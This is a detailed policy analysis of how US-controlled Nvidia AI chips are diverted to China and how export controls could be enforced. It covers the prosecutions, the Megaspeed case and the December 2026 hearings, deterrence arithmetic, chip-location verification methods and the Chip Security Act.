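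Under the act, BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case. If the president signed it in December, the ban on Blackwell chips could lapse in June 2028, by which time Nvidia plans to be selling much faster chips. Until then, the president could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi in exchange for rare earths or soybeans. The first President Bush objected to compulsory missile sanctions for much the same reason.

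According to McGuire, the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS already requires them under the November rule, but the administration could suspend that rule in trade talks, as it did with the rule on affiliates. It couldn't simply suspend a requirement that Congress had written into law, though it could still decide how many licences to grant.

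## How controlled chips are diverted and what deters it

A licence requirement works only when sellers apply for licences and buyers tell the truth about themselves. Many of the advanced chips in China got there by diversion, meaning someone sent them on from the declared buyer or country to a forbidden one.

### From an ordinary sale to a hidden buyer

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, or through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but they usually sell through a scattered network of small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Each resale makes it less likely that the buyer is a company Nvidia knows.

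US court filings describe roughly the same route each time. A small company orders servers in its own name. Its paperwork names a customer who will never use them, typically in a country where the sale needed no licence at the time. The servers go to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and another company sends them on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces this pattern through four federal cases. In one of them, the buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say dealt in chips, not real estate.

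Most people along a smuggling route see only their own part of it, and smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers after shipping the real ones to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Inside China the trade is fairly open, because buying and selling the chips there doesn't break Chinese law. The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that sellers were advertising the chips on social media. "It's like a seafood market," one distributor said. Some of the buyers are universities, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study of Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit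 networks.

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found Tencent researchers openly naming Nvidia's A100 and H100 in their papers, but it also describes Chinese companies stockpiling chips before new limits took effect and renting others from cloud providers. A research paper can therefore show that a Chinese team used a chip, but not how the team got access to it.

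### How many chips

The newest estimate of chip smuggling comes from a mismatch in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds the gap consistent with smuggling, since a seller has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but the buyer has no reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials. However, two countries' records rarely match even for legal trade, partly because goods pass through third ports, so some of the $3.2 billion gap may not involve restricted chips.

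In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate of smuggled computing power, covering all routes up to the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI gave a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

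The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range more than half. The bottom of the range is close to the number of chips that investigators and reporters had already identified as diverted or missing. Any higher figure depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which is very hard to know.

If an H100's worth of computing costs $20,000, the Malaysian gap would represent roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the median. That seems plausible for one important route among several.

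*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This may not be far from Epoch AI's median, because it counts chips rather than computing power, and one B200 has more computing power than two H100s.

Earlier estimates were lower and even less certain. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. As one check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can exaggerate, and two of them can advertise the same servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had earlier judged in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent". The estimates have probably risen both because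 the trade grew and because more people began looking for it.

The controls failed to prevent chip renting as well as smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Most of the renting was probably legal until the November 2026 rule.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

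The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, over chips worth billions of dollars. These are the main cases:

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Two people sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025 | Not comparable | Charged |
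| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Four hundred A100s went through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Charged |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | The owner shipped H100s and H200s under false labels | $160 million, including attempted exports | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Former Super Micro employees and others, New York, March and December 2026 | Servers went to a Southeast Asian company, which sent some of them on to China | $2.5 billion sold, of which $510 million went to China | One defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
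| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | Servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers | More than $300 million | Owner arrested |

On 8 December, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the New York case. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), each of the three current defendants faces three counts of conspiracy, one each to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faces charges (Ehsan, 2026, *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*).

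*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper that proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, observes that investigators reconstructed these diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the chips were probably in use. The prosecutions may deter future smugglers, but they recover little hardware.

They also reach some people more easily than others. The owners of Hao Global and Earthmade were in the United States. Shao is a fugitive, and The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that another defendant, a citizen of Taiwan, is at large. American prosecutors can seldom put the final buyer in China on trial.

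### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that, according to Grunewald, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If the servers stayed in Southeast Asia, renting them out was not an offence under BIS's published position at the time. But Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences if its headquarters were really in China, and anyone who sent the restricted servers to China without a licence broke US law.

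The doubts about Megaspeed's headquarters rest on circumstantial evidence. McGuire, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, writes that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its new Singapore owner took over. McGuire adds that Megaspeed had no customers then and no experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, but still won a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing.

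None of this proves that Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company, because new cloud companies often borrow heavily against a large customer's promise to rent their chips. But a bank would want to know who was backing such a borrower, and the seller of a controlled product had at least as much reason to ask.

The evidence that Megaspeed sent servers to China is also untested. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the Department of Justice alleges that the New York defendants diverted servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say Shao used his own companies as a front for Megaspeed's orders, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has ruled on these claims, and Megaspeed is not a defendant. The company says it conducted "lawful business", according to The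 Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't find that any diversion took place. The companies can still run the servers they have but can't easily get new ones from suppliers that follow US law.

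### What Nvidia knew

According to the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

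Nvidia may have had an earlier hint. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Such a request would prompt a cautious company to check who the customer was, even though it isn't an order to stop selling and need not reveal what investigators suspect.

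Nvidia's defence is that it blocked Megaspeed without being ordered to. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to require a company to get a licence before supplying a particular customer. The government suspected Megaspeed from 2024 but didn't blacklist it until 17 months after the visit to its offices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay.

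The investigation's transfer from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is also in dispute. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 and mentioned having permission from Commerce's under secretary for export controls. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". The Justice Department has since brought charges, which counts against any suggestion that the transfer was meant to suppress the case.

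McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia blocked it. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and Nvidia's customers could sell to Aivres without a licence because it is in the United States.

### The hearings of December 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him in private for about 11 hours. He wrote in his opening statement that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed hadn't sent any chips on to China. The committees' Republican majority reported that Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. Gregory Meeks, the senior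 Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China.

Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the two written statements. The later one says only "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". It also leaves out an earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, although Huang defended Nvidia's compliance at the hearing.

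*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. According to McGuire, Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Huang didn't say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire considers the most important question. That number should be in the sales records of Nvidia and its server makers, so investigators can find it without relying on anyone's memory.

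The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for every "is informed" letter it had issued since January 2025. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Meeks wants to know why officials didn't share their concerns with Nvidia.

Brian Mast, a Republican chairman, accused Huang of "willful blindness", which is not a defence under US export law. The hearings showed that Huang knew very little about a multibillion-dollar customer, but they did not establish whether Nvidia's compliance staff had noticed warning signs and ignored them.

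### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys chips worth V and resells them in China at a markup m, so an undetected shipment earns m × V. If investigators catch the smuggler, the profit goes and there is a fine of twice the shipment's value. With a chance p of being caught, smuggling pays as long as

(1 − p) × m × V > p × 2 × V

The value V cancels out, and smuggling stops being profitable when p reaches m/(2 + m). This threshold is 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent, for a markup m of 50 percent, and 33 percent for a markup of 100 percent.

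Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation. Applied Materials' $252 million settlement was the legal maximum, which implies that its illegal shipments were worth $126 million.

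The markup is harder to estimate. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found Chinese sellers quoting about 50 percent above American prices for B200 servers. The smuggler has to share that markup with agents, shippers and resellers, so the profit is smaller and the threshold is probably below 20 percent.

Fines deter a shell company much less because it has few assets to lose. A US attorney described Hao Global as having "virtually no assets or resources". If a company's assets are worth only 5 percent of the shipment, it can lose at most 0.05V in fines, even if the legal maximum is doubled. The threshold for a 50 percent markup then rises to 0.5/0.55, or 91 percent.

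| What the smuggler loses if caught | Threshold at 50% markup | Threshold at 100% markup |
|---|---|---|
| The full fine of twice the value | 20% | 33% |
| Only the goods, bought with the smuggler's own money | 33% | 50% |
| Only a shell company's assets, worth 5% of the shipment | 91% | 95% |
| A shell company's assets, plus prison that feels as bad as losing twice the value | 20% | 33% |
| The full fine, plus prison that feels as bad as losing twice the value | 11% | 20% |

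Seizing a shipment deters smugglers better than fining a shell company does, but only if the smugglers own the goods. If the Chinese buyer paid in advance, the buyer bears the loss.

Prison terms can deter a shell company's owner, who can't escape a sentence by abandoning the company, but they don't grow in proportion to the shipment. Suppose someone regards the likely sentence as equivalent to losing $10 million. That is twice the value of a $5 million shipment, so it deters as well as the full fine. But it is only a tenth of the value of a $100 million shipment, and the threshold for deterring an owner who can safely abandon the company is then 83 percent. The threat of prison has almost no effect on someone American police can't reach.

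The calculation treats each shipment separately, which makes smuggling look safer than it is. Investigators who find one shipment can use the same bank and shipping records to find the others. Suppose a ring makes 20 equal shipments, and discovering any one of them, even after the last has gone, exposes them all. At a 50 percent markup, deterring the ring takes a 20 percent chance of catching it. A chance of only about 1.1 percent per shipment is enough, since 1 − 0.989²⁰ is about 0.2. Smugglers with money to lose would therefore be fairly easy to deter, so we should expect smugglers to use companies that have none.

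The four cases that Dennis adds up involve about $974 million in chips, servers and payments. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate are worth $13.2 billion, so these cases cover about 7 percent of the total, which is a rough guess at the real chance of being caught. Counting all $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case would raise the share to about 22 percent, but prosecutors say that only $510 million of those reached China.

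Both figures are crude, because more cases may follow and an indictment may not lead to punishment. If the true amount of smuggling is at the top of Epoch AI's range, the shares fall to about 3 and 9 percent. Even the optimistic figure of 22 percent is barely above the threshold for a smuggler who can pay the full fine, and far below the threshold for a shell company.

### What BIS can watch

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which is still less than a tenth of what Megaspeed alone reportedly spent on servers. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would be short of resources even with the larger budget, and they describe its technology as outdated.

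BIS has little presence abroad. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed 54 pre-shipment checks that fiscal year, about one for every 565 licence applications, and before November 2026 most sales to Singapore and Malaysia didn't involve an application.

More visits would help less than expected, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be in the building. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS's licence and export records show what a company has received over time, but not what it still has. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. An inspector who counts 5,000 chips in a data centre may not be able to tell that there should be 8,000.

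BIS has been much better at collecting money from established companies. The record penalties of 2025 and 2026 came largely from firms such as Cadence and Applied Materials, which had assets, American lawyers and a reason to settle. These penalties are good evidence that BIS can punish a company that sells directly to a forbidden buyer, but they show little about whether it can deter a newly registered reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

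BIS can't watch thousands of resellers, so the companies at the top of the supply chain are appealing enforcement targets instead. There are few of them, they know their direct customers, and they can pay fines.

### How far sellers can police their customers

Established suppliers are easy to deter in principle. If a server maker earns 10 percent on a sale, a penalty of twice the sale's value makes a forbidden sale unprofitable on average once the chance of paying the penalty reaches about 5 percent. The supplier would also risk its reputation and its access to Nvidia's chips.

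But investigators who find the servers in China must also prove what the supplier knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for chips a distributor or reseller sells on only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Suppose investigators discover 20 percent of diversions and can prove the supplier's knowledge in a fifth of those. The supplier then faces a 4 percent chance of a penalty, and the sale is worth the risk again.

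BIS's guidance narrows this gap. If a deal raises red flags, the exporter has to ask questions, and it can't "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. Even without spies or inspectors, Megaspeed's suppliers could have asked why a company with $33 million in assets wanted billions of dollars' worth of servers, who was paying for them, and who owned the new parent company.

Huang replies that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire reports that Huang also refused to accept responsibility for whom Nvidia's customers sell to. Huang's argument has some force, because Nvidia can't compel a reseller in another country to open its books and can't see intelligence about Chinese front companies unless the government shares it. Other companies also kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped.

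The argument that a seller cannot know where its chips end up is most convincing for small orders. The Earthmade case includes RTX 4090 and 5090 chips, which Nvidia sells mainly for video games, and nobody could reasonably expect Nvidia to track every one. The argument is much weaker when a single customer buys $4.6 billion worth of servers. Very few companies in Southeast Asia buy on that scale, and Nvidia had certified this one as a cloud provider. A duty to check could therefore grow with the size of the order, so that a small reseller's paperwork stays simple while a new company that wants 10,000 chips has to prove who owns and finances it.

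Refusing a doubtful customer can also cost Nvidia less when buyers want more chips than it can make, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. In a slower market, Nvidia would lose the whole sale and have more reason to accept the customer's word, so a voluntary system would be weakest when Nvidia most needed the business.

McGuire describes the hearings as evidence of a "massive compliance failure" and a warning about outsourcing enforcement to private companies. The companies should still be held responsible, because BIS doesn't have the staff to replace them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having independent auditors check whether exporters really investigate their customers. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, and they would need protection from commercial pressure if exporters chose and paid them.

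The government can do its part with less effort by telling sellers what it suspects. An "is informed" letter about Megaspeed in 2024 would have removed any doubt about what the recipient knew, and letters to the server makers could have closed the routes that stayed open after Nvidia's block. Investigators may have hesitated because such a letter can alert the suspect, but secrecy mattered less after BIS agents visited Megaspeed's offices in June 2025.

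Nvidia has since created two executive compliance roles and a board committee on export controls, and it is expanding its use of Fleet Intelligence, software it says will help combat smuggling. Better checks before a sale should catch more companies like Megaspeed, whose finances looked odd from the start, but not a buyer that looks honest and decides a year later to resell its servers.

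## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Catching a buyer that resells its servers requires checking again after delivery, and the MTCR has never given its members a way to do that. The closest precedent in missile control is the UN's monitoring of Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald recall that UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to make sure nobody ran forbidden tests. Iraq had just lost a war and could not refuse the cameras.

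Companies that buy AI chips have a better reason to accept checks, because most of them want more chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. Some show where the chips are, and the rest show who bought them or what the buyer does with them.

### Registers and random samples

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners, which would give inspectors the inventory they now lack and ideally also cover resales between foreign companies. BIS already requires data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users" to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending this to everyone would be harder, because foreign resellers and their governments would have to cooperate. A smuggler would not report the resale, but the register would then falsely list certain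 chips as still in Malaysia, and an inspector could check whether they were there.

The inspector doesn't have to count everything. If a fraction f of the registered chips has gone and the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 to China. An inspector who asks to see 30 of the 10,000, chosen at random, has a 96 percent chance of discovering that some are missing. If the data centre has sent only 100, that chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would need to ask for about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling would therefore probably detect the large-scale diversion that prosecutors allege in the New York case, but it could easily miss a manager who secretly sells a few servers.

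Inspectors also need to confirm that the chips in the sample are real, since smugglers have allegedly shown inspectors dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and comparing the guides' credentials with names submitted in advance. The best test is to have the chip, while switched on, sign a message with the secret key that recent AI chips contain. This key is much harder to copy than a serial-number sticker.

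BIS could ask owners to send in particular chips instead of inspecting them on site. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to get the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. Someone who had smuggled that chip to Shenzhen would have to find it and get it back across the border in time. Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre swapped about 0.45 percent of them a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls. The embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff.

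Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal any tampering. A data centre could install similar cameras, each filmed by another, or its staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor told them which rack to open. Unexpected instructions make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video, but Avellar and Grunewald still consider video less reliable than a visit.

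Inspectors who visit only the sites they have been told about can miss activity elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities failed to reveal the secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange on its own clock. The owner can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and another machine can't produce it without the key.

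Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, and the chip needs at least p milliseconds to sign the message, then

distance ≤ 200 × (t − p) / 2

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, or within 800 km if signing is known to take at least 2 ms. If the signing time is uncertain, it is safest to set p to zero and accept the larger distance.

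Real networks are slower than this because cables follow indirect routes and routers hold messages in queues. A chip 300 km away might take 10 ms to answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound, which makes it less useful but still correct. Only a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Errors in the landmark's measurement matter less, since a mistake of 0.1 ms shifts the bound by only 10 km.

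This is precise enough for the busiest smuggling route. The nearest part of China to Singapore is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 20 ms to respond to a Singapore landmark by fibre. A chip in a data centre just across the water in Malaysia should respond in a few milliseconds. Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away, so a chip that took longer than 1.4 ms to respond could be in China. A landmark there would have to be very close to the data centre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which can identify a country but not a building.

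An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can easily add delay, so the rules have to treat a persistently slow chip as suspicious. Removing delay is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could lease dark fibre, spare cable usable as a private, direct line, to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would work against a system that estimates distance from normal internet delays, but not against one that uses only the physical limit on signal speed. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use that figure. A reply within 10 ms would then place the chip within 1,500 km, and a round trip between Singapore and a chip in Hainan would still take at least about 13 ms.

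The more serious attacks are on the key and the landmark. If smugglers extracted a chip's key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that even governments with specialised laboratories would struggle to extract thousands of keys, because they would have to open and probe each chip. A flaw in the firmware, the basic software built into every chip, would be much more dangerous because attackers who found it once could use it on all of them. Someone who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements.

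The method also gives no information about a chip that is in a crate or disconnected from the network. A smuggler can always leave the chip offline, so the check works only if a chip that has not responded after a reasonable time for repairs counts as failing.

Checking where chips are is at least cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates that setup and several years of maintenance would cost less than $1 million. Both cite the same earlier study, so one of them has probably misread it. Even the higher estimate is less than 0.3 percent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on servers.

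### Who is using the chips

A forbidden customer can use a chip even if the chip stays where it should be. Since November 2026 an operator has needed a licence to rent more than about 330 B200s to a Chinese company, so BIS has to know who the customers are and how much they use.

Cloud providers already have much of this information because they need it for billing. An auditor could estimate a customer's total computing as

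operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

The American rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. For example, a customer with 300 B200s would stay below the limit. Running at 40 percent of each chip's peak of 4,500 trillion operations a second, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a month and could reach 10²⁵ in about seven months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

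Customers can also divide their work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 percent in cooperative tests, but researchers haven't systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work.

Checks on customers' identities have a similar weakness. A provider can look up owners, directors and business records, and ask why a small biology laboratory wants thousands of chips, but a well-funded front company can choose a line of business that explains the order.

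### How ready the methods are

Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods by whether anyone already uses something similar and how reliably they would catch an evader. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of technical readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Method | In use already? (Avellar and Grunewald) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
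| Tracing resale and shipping records | Partly | Low | Near-term, for a full chip register |
| Site inspections | Yes | High | Deployable now |
| Remote cameras | Partly | Medium | Not rated separately |
| Random return requests | No | High | Not rated |
| Timing a chip's replies | No | High | Near-term, if done in software |
| Identity checks on customers | Yes | Medium | Near-term, for cloud providers |
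| Audits of cloud use | No | Medium | Deployable now, for billing data |

Most of the apparent disagreements come from answering different questions. For instance, cloud providers collect usage data, but nobody yet audits it for export control. Avellar and Grunewald also say their effectiveness ratings are their own judgement, not test results. Their "high" rating for the timing method seems generous, because a smuggler can defeat it by unplugging the chip if nobody then investigates.

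The most ambitious mechanisms are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, because making it impossible isn't realistic. BIS may not need even meters that show evidence of tampering to address smuggling at first, because inspections and timing checks can use existing chips.

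### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In March 2026 the American chipmakers' association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports tracking, has said Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

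Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are in authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). While the tool was optional, smugglers had no reason to install it.

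On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and Megaspeed was one. The requirement covers the riskiest large buyers, but Nvidia gave no start date, and a reseller that isn't a cloud company could be exempt. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers with its own software, so the results would be more convincing if BIS or an independent auditor could test them.

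### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a short bill that would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version without opposition in March 2026. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a longer and looser text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

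Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 210 days to recommend methods and a year to issue a final rule. Exported AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether anyone had diverted them. Commerce could choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for
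- timing checks by landmark servers
- any other method that gives significant confidence.

Commerce could vary the method by region and company, so an American cloud provider in Germany might only have to sign a statement while a new company in Malaysia had to run timing checks. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require sellers to supply that information. The final rule could require companies to report chips that fail a check. Breaking the rules would carry the same penalties as other export violations.

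The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, location locks or hardware changes. It lets Commerce waive the requirements in narrow circumstances if foreign chips without such checks are hurting American competitiveness. It also calls on Commerce to consider whether countries could get easier access to chips that have the mechanisms, which would reward verification.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" in the March version because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the June amendment uses the same wording. Commerce could fix this by choosing random dates. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the president signs the act this month, the rule might not arrive until December 2027. It would apply to chips that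 companies export or transfer, so it might not cover chips already in a foreign data centre until someone moved them.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, less than 3 percent of the administration's one-year budget request for BIS. This small cost suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

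The final text of the defence bill includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December.

### What happens after a failed check

Verification can't replace sanctions by itself, since a company that loses nothing when it fails a check has no reason to pass. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say that their methods detect violations, but someone still has to investigate and act. Good detection may, however, allow much milder penalties.

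The mildest useful penalty is to stop supplying the company. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of chips a year and earns $15 million from each year's purchase. If it resold this year's chips in China, it would make $50 million, which is $35 million more than it would earn honestly. If it is caught, it loses its next nine purchases, worth $135 million in profit. If we ignore that later profits are worth less today, diversion stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches 35/135, or 26 percent.

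That is a little above even the optimistic estimate of the share of smuggling that prosecutors now uncover. With regular timing checks and inspections, the chance of detection might be 80 or 90 percent, and the company would obey without any fine or trial, even though American police couldn't arrest its managers.

A shell company that plans to place only one order has no future purchases to lose. Sellers could therefore start new customers on small orders and increase them only after the first chips pass their checks. A smuggler could still steal the first small batch, but would have to behave honestly for years to get a large one. The United States used the same principle when it offered Russia launch contracts spread over many years.

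Refusing repairs or updates would be a much weaker penalty. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to replace only about 45 a year. Software updates matter more, because new AI programs and security fixes may depend on them, but a smuggler might get copies from someone else.

Nvidia already uses access to future chips to control its customers. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their own customers before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). These demands, too, would be harder to enforce if chips stopped being scarce.

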